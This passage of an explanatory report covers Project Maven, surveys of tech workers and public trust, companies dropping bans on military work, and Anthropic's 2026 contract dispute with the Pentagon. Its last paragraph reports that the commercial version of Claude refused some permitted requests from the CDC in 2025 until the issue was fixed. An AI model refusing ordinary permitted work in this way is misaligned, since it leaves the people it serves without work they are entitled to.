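They also ran an experiment in which respondents imagined their employer bidding for a Pentagon contract, with the type of contract varied at random. Of those given a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to take part, compared with 42% of those given augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. The 42% represents eight people out of 19, so the exact figure is unreliable, but respondents across all the groups clearly preferred humanitarian work to battlefield work.

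Very few survey respondents said they would resign or protest in public. The most common response to a battlefield project was to avoid working on it, which a large company can easily accommodate. Google was unusual because thousands of employees went further and signed a demand. They didn't need to represent the profession to win, because managers had to worry about the employees most likely to leave, and a survey average is a poor guide to them.

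Academic researchers seem to have been warier than engineers in industry. In a 2019 survey, 524 people who had published at the leading AI conferences overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They objected less to other military projects, particularly logistics software. They had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and a great deal in international and scientific organisations. A year earlier, the general public had ranked the military at or near the top for trust.

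Maven fell between the uses that researchers condemned and those they tolerated. It did not fire weapons, but it was much closer to an air strike than logistics software is. Much of the argument inside Google was about which kind of use it resembled more.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American military, surveyed software engineers in 2021, as CSET noted when it compared the two studies. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reports that RAND found no unbridgeable gap, and that the attitudes of Silicon Valley employees had a good deal in common with those of people in the defence industry. All these surveys of professionals date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. "Military AI" then mostly meant image recognition and planning software, so the surveys are a poor guide to what engineers now think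 of a model that can write code and plan operations.

### Criticism from business, and Google's reply

Some of the loudest critics of technology companies that avoided working with the Pentagon were executives whose own firms sold to it. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said that "this country is in trouble" if big technology companies turn their backs on the Defense Department. Amazon was competing for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. Alexander Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, wrote in 2020 that people sent into danger should get what they need to do their job. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, called for "unprecedented partnerships between government and industry".

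The argument isn't wrong just because Bezos and Karp had a commercial interest in making it. If a democracy's best engineers decline to work on its defence, the work may go to worse engineers, whose software may make more mistakes, including about who is a civilian. The staff's answer, in their letter, was that Google could not hand the moral responsibility for its technology to third parties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also supported the decision and called it a win for ethical AI principles. So did Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who opposed all military uses of the technology.

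Google denied the charge that it had abandoned the military. In an email in March 2019, Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that the company was still exploring work with the military on cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care.

### Who did the work instead

Walker's email also said that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over Google's work on Maven, The Intercept (2019) reported. That company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service without using Google's AI products. Google had worked closely with the Pentagon on the handover, and its own ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier.

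Google's refusal kept its engineers and AI products out of the project, but its servers may still have been used for part of the work. On a strict reading, that would breach the staff letter's second demand, which also covered contractors. Google could answer that it rents servers to many kinds of customers and that the staff had objected to something more specific, a "customized AI surveillance engine".

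The Pentagon was always likely to find a replacement for Google. A Google executive described the original competition for Maven as a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". Amazon had been in the running, and its cloud division already handled some of the programme's computing. The Pentagon could turn to several other suppliers, unlike the FBI when it wanted software that only Apple could sign. Some of those suppliers advertised their military work while Google was defending its own to its staff.

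Maven did not depend on Google. CNAS's *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017) reported that the military had deployed the system in the Middle East by December 2017. Air Force analysts were not due to start testing Google's part until June 2018, so other companies probably built the first version used in the field. A month after news of Google's involvement broke, the Pentagon gave the programme another $100 million.

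Later contractors included Palantir, Amazon's cloud division, the weapons maker Anduril and, until 2026, Anthropic, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. The Pentagon credits Maven with helping find targets for American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024 and with locating hostile vessels in the Red Sea.

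## Trust falls and companies return to military work, 2018 to 2025

Google employees warned in 2018 that the company would lose the public's trust if it did military work. Over the next seven years Americans lost some of their trust in technology companies, but the companies returned to military work. By July 2025 the Pentagon had AI contracts with four leading developers, including Google. By then Google had dropped its pledge not to build weapons, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had dropped its ban on military use.

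### How far trust fell

The share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*. The share who saw a negative effect nearly doubled, to 33%. Views worsened by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans. In 2018, 55% told Pew that technology companies had too much power and influence, and 72% thought social media sites probably censored political views the companies disliked. Neither complaint concerned military contracts, so Project Maven probably contributed little to the decline.

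Pew then moved the question from telephone interviews to an online panel. In the online survey of summer 2019, 58% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saw a positive effect, well above the telephone figure for the same year. Pew warns in *Republicans increasingly critical of several major U.S. institutions* that the two kinds of survey are not directly comparable. In the telephone poll, 18% gave no opinion or volunteered that the effect was mixed or neutral. Online respondents have no interviewer to say that to, so more of them probably pick a side.

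The online figures show a smaller fall and a partial recovery. Pew Research Center's *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties* reported that 49% were positive and 47% negative in October 2022. By January 2024 the positive share had risen to 53%, according to Pew's *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024).

Gallup instead asks people how much confidence they have in each of a list of institutions, with "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" and "very little" as the possible answers. The share giving one of the top two answers for "large technology companies" fell from 32% in 2020, when Gallup first included them, to 24% in 2025 (Gallup, 2026). Each reading has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the margin on the change between two readings is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The eight-point fall is larger than that, but none of the year-to-year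 changes is.

| Year | Large technology companies (Gallup) | The military (Gallup) | Federal government (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | not asked | 74% | not asked |
| 2019 | not asked | 73% | 17% |
| 2020 | 32% | 72% | 20% |
| 2021 | 29% | 69% | 24% |
| 2022 | 26% | 64% | 20% |
| 2023 | 26% | 60% | 16% |
| 2024 | 27% | 61% | 22% |
| 2025 | 24% | 62% | 17% |

Gallup's series also starts in June 2020, early in the pandemic, when Americans had just become much more confident in many institutions. Confidence in the medical system had risen from 36% to 51% in a year, and in public schools from 29% to 41%. Most of these gains soon disappeared. Confidence in the 15 other institutions that Gallup asked about in both 2020 and 2025 fell by an average of 7.7 points, almost exactly as much as confidence in technology companies. Much of the fall for technology companies may therefore have had little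 to do with anything they did.

Public trust in technology companies seems to have fared worse than trust in other institutions after 2023. In September 2025, Morning Consult (2025) found that average trust in a range of American institutions was at a four-year high, while trust in "Big Tech" had fallen since late 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (2024) reports that the share of Americans who said social media companies had too much political power rose from 72% in 2020 to 78% in February 2024.

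### Trust in AI companies

Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, has one of the few series on trust in AI companies that began before ChatGPT. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reported that trust in these companies had dropped over five years from 50% to 35% among Americans and from 61% to 53% worldwide. Edelman advises companies on how to win trust, so it has an interest in publicising low trust.

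The Axios report also gave American figures by party: 38% of Democrats trusted AI companies, as did 25% of independents and 24% of Republicans. These cannot average to the national figure of 35% unless more than three-quarters of the sample were Democrats. The national and party figures presumably came from different samples, so the 15-point fall should be read with some caution.

In August 2024, 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in American companies "to develop and use AI responsibly", and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The AI experts Pew surveyed were nearly as sceptical of both. The figure for companies was still 59% in a 2026 Pew survey, The Next Web (2026) reported, while a separate series by Gallup and Bentley University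 showed a slight improvement in trust in how businesses use AI. Low trust in AI companies is well documented, but there is less evidence that it kept falling after 2024.

Gallup ran a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with China in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. When asked who should write the rules, 54% said the government should make them for companies, 53% said companies should agree on shared rules, and only 16% said each company should be allowed to write its own. People could evidently choose more than one answer, since the shares add up to more than 100%.

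That 16% looks bad for a company that sets its own red lines, but a few months later 53% of the ITIF sample said companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used. The two results are compatible because Gallup asked who should regulate the industry, and many people who want the government to do that may still think a company can turn down a particular job. A company might do better with the public if it presented a refusal as its own decision about what to sell than if it claimed to be setting the rules for military AI.

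### Trust in the government and the military

When a company refuses the Pentagon, the public may trust the military more than the company. In Gallup's series, confidence in the military exceeded confidence in large technology companies by 40 points in 2020 and 38 points in 2025. Confidence in both fell at about the same rate over that period.

Anderson, Shaw and Classen (2025), in *National Defense Survey*, found a steeper decline for the military. In their poll for the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, which favours a strong defence, the share of people with a "great deal" of confidence in the military fell from 70% in 2018 to 49% in 2025. The military was still the most trusted institution in the poll. In 2025, 77% had at least "some" confidence in it, compared with 59% for the technology industry.

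The federal government as a whole is far less popular. Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*, reported that 17% of Americans trusted "the government in Washington" to do what is right always or most of the time in September 2025. The share was also 17% in March 2019, then rose to 27% at the start of the pandemic before falling back. It has not been above 30% since 2007.

It therefore matters a great deal whom a company appears to be refusing. A dispute with the armed forces puts it up against soldiers, whom most people respect, rather than politicians in Washington, whom most Americans distrust. Apple's opponent in 2016 was the FBI during a terrorism investigation, about as sympathetic an opponent as a government could offer.

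### The parties change places

Democrats' and Republicans' views of technology companies often moved in opposite directions, so most of the change does not show up in national averages. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Republicans with a positive view fell from 58% to 38%, while Democrats' views held up. Twitter and Facebook, which Republicans already suspected of censorship, suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021. The Republican share then recovered to 49% by January 2024, when 58% of Democrats had a positive view.

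Democrats' trust in the technology industry fell after Trump returned to office in 2025. In Gallup's June 2024 poll, 32% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans had confidence in large technology companies (Gallup, 2024). A year later, Democrats' confidence had fallen by at least ten points and Republicans' had not fallen, according to Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low*. Between the two polls, the leaders of several of the biggest companies attended Trump's inauguration. The Harris Poll described the same reversal in companies' reputations, under way since 2024, and attributed Democrats' scepticism largely to worries about jobs and concentrated power.

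Trust in the state changed even more sharply.

| | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the federal government (Pew, May 2024 and September 2025) | 35% | 9% | 11% | 26% |
| Confidence in the military (Gallup, June of each year) | 65% | 44% | 70% | 88% |

Deseret News (2025) reported that the gap between the parties in confidence in the military grew from five points to 44 in the year to 2025. The military itself had hardly changed. Gallup suggested that confidence may depend less on how well an institution does its job than on who controls it.

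In 2025 a company that refused the Trump administration could expect most of its support to come from Democrats, whose trust in the government was at its lowest since pollsters first asked about it in 1958. But Democrats were also losing confidence in technology companies. They might back a refusal because they disliked the president, without becoming loyal to the company or convinced by its reasons.

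### Microsoft keeps its headset contract

The companies' behaviour followed a different pattern from the polls. In November 2018, a month after Google left the JEDI competition, the US Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The headset would show maps and targets, and the army said it wanted to increase soldiers' "lethality".

In February 2019 a group of Microsoft employees published an open letter that called on the company to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and appoint an outside ethics board. More than 100 of the company's more than 130,000 employees soon signed it, while Google's letter against Maven had drawn thousands of signatures. Within days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told CNN that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to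 protect their freedoms. The company had already said that employees who objected to military work could ask to move to another project, which is what most respondents in the CSET survey said they would want.

The pressure on Microsoft to drop its army headset contract came entirely from inside the company, with no large public campaign. Keeping the contract did Microsoft no obvious harm, and in 2021 the army agreed to buy headsets in a deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The programme's problems came from the headsets themselves, which gave some soldiers headaches and nausea in testing. In February 2025 Microsoft announced that Anduril would take over the programme.

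### The police and facial recognition, 2020

A public campaign did play a part in the next set of limits, which concerned facial recognition software. This software compares a face in a picture with a database of known faces. MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini and her colleagues had shown that several companies' systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Since 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had campaigned to stop Amazon selling its version, Rekognition, to police. In one test, the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon defended the product for two years.

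On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. IBM announced on 8 June that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. Microsoft said on 11 June that it did not sell facial recognition to American police departments and would not do so until Congress passed a law governing it.

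In Gallup's poll that June, confidence in the police fell from 53% to 48%, while confidence in most other institutions rose. But no poll had shown a majority against facial recognition. In 2019 Pew found that 56% of Americans trusted law enforcement to use it responsibly, while only 36% trusted technology companies to. The companies probably responded to the protests, their own staff and a campaign that already had its arguments ready.

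These limits cost the companies little. Facial recognition earned IBM very little, and Microsoft said it had no police customers. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021, when Congress had still passed no law on the technology. None of the three companies openly reversed its decision, but their refusals did not prevent much, because police forces could buy from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. In January 2024 the Justice Department's list of its AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the suspension and pointed out that the software has uses other than matching faces.

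### OpenAI and Google change their rules

OpenAI's usage policy originally banned "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company deleted those words, and The Intercept noticed the change two days later. The new version still barred customers from using OpenAI's products to harm people or to develop or use weapons, but a company could now sell the Pentagon a tool built on OpenAI's models as long as it was not a weapon. This rule was much vaguer than a ban on military customers.

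OpenAI did not make the change in response to public demand. It said that some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make open-source software more secure. A small group of protesters gathered outside its San Francisco office in February. In December 2024 OpenAI went further and agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defending American forces against drones. Its models would help the company decide how to respond to an attack. Some employees questioned the deal on internal message boards, but there was no revolt like the one over Maven.

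OpenAI's competitors were also moving toward military work. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to them through Palantir and Amazon.

Google began returning to military work before it changed its principles. In December 2022 the Pentagon included it, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, in a cloud-computing programme worth up to $9 billion that replaced JEDI. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after staff held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The following month almost 200 employees of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts.

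On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates accepted norms, less than seven years after adopting it. In its place Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the change by writing in a blog post that a global competition for AI leadership was under way and that democracies should lead in AI. Nobody outside Google had campaigned publicly for the change. Human rights groups condemned it afterwards and some staff complained, but the company did not reconsider.

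### The July 2025 contracts

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave OpenAI a contract in June 2025 and announced similar ones for Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 14 July. Each was worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon could spend much less. The companies were to build prototypes of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, for use in combat planning, intelligence and office work.

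There was no public campaign for or against most of these contracts. The exception was xAI, whose award drew criticism from Democrats in Congress. Its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages less than a week before the announcement. With four suppliers, the Pentagon did not depend on any one of them and could more easily replace a company that later refused a request.

The public was hesitant about military AI, but support rose when pollsters raised foreign competition. When Anderson and colleagues asked in autumn 2025 about integrating AI further into the military, 27% said it was a good idea, 24% said it was a bad one, and 47% said it was too soon to say. Support rose to 38% when interviewers added that military experts thought it could give America an advantage over China. Telling people that policy already kept human decision-makers in charge, especially over lethal force, made no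 difference, perhaps because they did not believe it or had already assumed it. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, found a similar effect for autonomous weapons. 39% favoured developing them and 48% were opposed, but if other countries developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed.

### Microsoft and Israeli intelligence

Two months later Microsoft cut off part of a military customer's service, which no other large technology company had done in these years. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence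 supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere.

Employees had campaigned against Microsoft's Israeli contracts for more than a year, under the name No Azure for Apartheid. They interrupted company events and occupied Smith's office in August, and Microsoft fired several of them. Some shareholders were also pressing for a review. American opinion had turned against the war. In a Gallup poll that July, 60% disapproved of Israel's military action in Gaza and 32% approved. But the company acted only after journalists published evidence, which the company's lawyers could check, that a customer was breaking Microsoft's terms of service.

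The refusal was also narrow, since Microsoft kept its other business with Israel, including cybersecurity services. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved the data off Microsoft's servers and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Microsoft had upheld its terms without ending the surveillance. The customer was also a foreign army, and Israel could not bar Microsoft from selling to the American government.

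### Why the limits came down

Falling trust is a poor explanation for the return to military work because the timing is wrong. The steepest fall in Pew's figures came before 2019. Google adopted its weapons pledge at about that time, and limits on facial recognition followed soon after, so low trust may have encouraged companies to make promises. When OpenAI and Google dropped their promises in 2024 and early 2025, Pew's figure had recovered a little and Gallup's had been steady for three years. The public had not asked for the change either. In Gallup's 2025 survey, more people opposed autonomous weapons than supported them, unless another country built them first.

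The change of government does not explain the start of the retreat either, because OpenAI changed its policy a year before Trump took office and the November 2024 agreements came while Joe Biden was still president. In October 2024, Biden's administration had directed security agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models, though with a list of forbidden uses. Trump's return probably made it easier for Google to announce its decision 15 days after his inauguration, when seeming too friendly to the Pentagon carried little political risk.

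The companies most often cited competition with China as their reason for returning to military work. Anderson and colleagues found that the share of Americans naming China as the greatest threat rose from 21% in 2018 to 48% in 2025. But the companies' argument was not new. Robert Work had started Maven because of China, and Google left it anyway. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably also changed some engineers' minds about defence work by giving them an example of a democracy that needed weapons.

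Money explains more, because the companies wanted a place in a market much larger than the contracts themselves. OpenAI was earning about $10 billion a year by June 2025, so a contract worth at most $200 million would not have changed its prospects. Google's cloud revenue grew from about $6 billion in 2018 to $43 billion in 2024, and a cloud company that will not serve the armed forces gives up one of the world's biggest buyers of computing. AI developers also needed enormous sums for computing power and had reason to want a friendly government on matters such as energy, regulation and exports. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a first year of their products for $1, which makes sense only as a bid for future business and goodwill.

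The employees who had forced Google out of Maven also had less power. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and its rivals made large cuts too. Managers who had once worried about resignations could now fire protesters. This probably mattered more than national opinion, because only employees had been able to do a company serious harm for taking military work.

Distrust may still have made the promises easier to abandon. People who never believed a company's pledge have little reason to punish the company for breaking it. OpenAI deleted its military ban in January 2024. It said that about 100 million people used ChatGPT each week in November 2023, and about 800 million in October 2025. Most users had probably never heard of the ban or its removal.

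## Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, January to March 2026

Anthropic's military work was further along than that of the other three AI developers that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers that could read Top Secret documents. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, but Scientific American reported in February 2026 that their tools were not yet running on its classified networks. The Pentagon therefore depended most on Anthropic, the only one of the four that would not accept its new terms.

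The lawsuits that followed made much of the private argument public. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in August, sets out the undisputed facts. In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, which introduces the Pentagon's side of the story, the defence blogger CDR Salamander (2026) complained that there were still few first-hand accounts of the details.

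### Two exceptions in a contract

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the armed forces also used Claude for simulation and operational planning. The policy always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

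Anthropic defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. It objected to them because it considered current AI models too unreliable, but it accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. It did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine. It offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

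The surveillance limit was closer to a matter of principle. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), Anthropic particularly wanted to stop the military from using Claude to spy on Americans by analysing records such as their locations. Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and neither of its two exceptions protected foreigners from mass surveillance. In a discussion of Amodei's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a non-American reader asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everyone except Americans was fine.

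Both limits were promises by the customer. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic also enforced the limits through safeguards built into its models. The court's description suggests that the safeguards did this much more in the commercial version than in the one the military used.

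### The January directive and the emails

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

The talks had already gone badly wrong by early December. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. The two sides' accounts differed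 starkly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic said its terms allowed missile defence. Anthropic may have thought a phone call was a generous way to handle emergencies, but Michael took it to mean asking a supplier's permission during an attack.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The text, which the R Street Institute quoted, said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for military force in general, not a higher one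 of its own. The directive also left Michael less room to compromise, because signing Anthropic's two exceptions would contradict his boss's policy.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. A court released the emails on 30 June. On 15 January, Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of "all lawful use cases". Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) opens with Amodei's email of 15 February, in which he worried that Anthropic's intent had "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" and objected to terms that would "completely remove our redlines".

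The emails show that Michael wanted the law to be the only limit, so that nobody at the Pentagon would have to check a military task against a supplier's list. Amodei wanted the contract to forbid two specific uses and was flexible about almost everything else. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found those terms unacceptable. Constantin, who reported on the emails in July, also pointed out Michael's stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The stock is a reason to look carefully at his motives, although Hegseth's directive would have created the same conflict whoever was negotiating.

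### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on 15 February that the Pentagon was pressing all four developers to accept use for "all lawful purposes" and was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company. Or he might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president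 power over private production for national defence. One official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

Amodei refused on 26 February in a public statement. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request, and that it would help with a smooth handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. He also noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

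The two sides' written positions may have been closer than their public statements. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the interviewer told Amodei that the Pentagon claimed to have agreed in principle to both restrictions. Amodei replied that it had sent wording that seemed to meet Anthropic's terms but contained qualifications that left the decision to the Pentagon's judgment. Michael mainly wanted the Pentagon to keep that decision. He publicly called Amodei a liar with a "God complex".

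At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. On its face, this would have barred a defence contractor from using Claude to answer customer emails. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

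Afterwards, on 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed it on 3 March. The two letters Anthropic received on 4 March were much narrower than Hegseth's post, because the laws they cited concern what the government buys. The letter that went before the California court excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems.

Michael warned in his memorandum that the department would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had gone public partly because it had so little power in private, and the Pentagon counted the publicity against it. A company that seeks public support may therefore be punished for doing so before that support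 can help it.

Yet on the morning of 4 March, two days after that memorandum, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language, commenting "I think we are very close here." The same day, The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei had told staff that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump. Fortune reported on 6 March that Amodei had apologised for the memo and that Michael denied talks were continuing. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) argued that the administration was trying to destroy Anthropic over modest ethical guidelines, but also scorned the company's latest statement as meek.

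On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases, one in a California district court and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, because Hegseth had used two different laws. According to Anthropic's brief in the Washington case, the designation there rests on a separate procurement statute. The California judge blocked the government's measures on 26 March.

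### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" language and claimed that its agreement had all the protections Anthropic had wanted, and more. It named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI gave a legal and a technical explanation of how a contract could allow every lawful use and still have red lines. The contract referred to laws and Pentagon policies that already restricted the uses covered by the red lines. OpenAI would also run its models on cloud servers, keep control of its safety software, and have security-cleared staff involved. These measures addressed a weakness in Anthropic's arrangement, which had clear wording but gave Anthropic no way of knowing whether the military was following it. OpenAI could at least hope to notice a breach, and perhaps to block it.

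The legal part was weaker. The clause on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen part of the limit by changing its own policy. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" and much of the public messaging about them "straight up lies". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and he wrote in anger, but his objection does not depend on his motives. A red line that follows the law adds no protection when the law permits what the company fears.

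An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the agreement on different grounds. OpenAI had said in a published FAQ that it could terminate the contract if the government violated its terms, though it did not expect that to happen. The essay called this a paradox of enforcement, because a supplier that ended its contract over surveillance would be acting much as Anthropic had, and Hegseth had just shown how he might respond.

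Customers and commentators objected to the deal immediately. According to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amended version within days. It contained new assurances, including a statement that the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon was evidently willing to put some limits in writing for a supplier that accepted its general principle. That fits the view that it cared more about who had authority over the uses of AI than about either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic, and The Decoder reported that an OpenAI representative said at a conference that the company was working to have it removed.

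### The Pentagon's case

Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress funds and oversees the armed forces, while Amodei is unelected. *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) reports Michael's warning that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that the people most accountable to the public should define the terms of war, rather than "profit-seeking corporations".

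This argument has force even for someone who agrees with both of Anthropic's limits. A company that can rule out surveillance can also rule out helping a particular ally, and voters can't remove its board. The military also buys software from many suppliers. If each had its own exceptions, an officer planning an operation would have to know all of them and how they interact. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. That was a fair description of its own conduct, but it doesn't guarantee that the next company would act the same way.

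The government's second claim was that the law already sets the limits. A former Pentagon official told Axios (*AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026) that the department had enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum, and that the dispute came from Anthropic's discomfort with how the Pentagon might use Claude, regardless of what the law allowed. The main policy on such weapons, a Pentagon directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Michael said the idea that the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans was "crazy", since the department was "not the FBI". If that is true, the two exceptions would have made no practical difference to the military. The Pentagon objected to promising a supplier that it would obey the law, and to letting the supplier hold it to more than the law required.

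The Pentagon's practical argument was that a supplier's restrictions could fail troops in battle. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) described how defence leaders had realised that Claude had become indispensable and that they could lose access to it. Michael said in court papers that an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the technology's use in a military operation. AFPI argues in its brief that a supplier able to withhold or restrict critical technology creates a risk to operations even if it never intends sabotage. There was a small precedent in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

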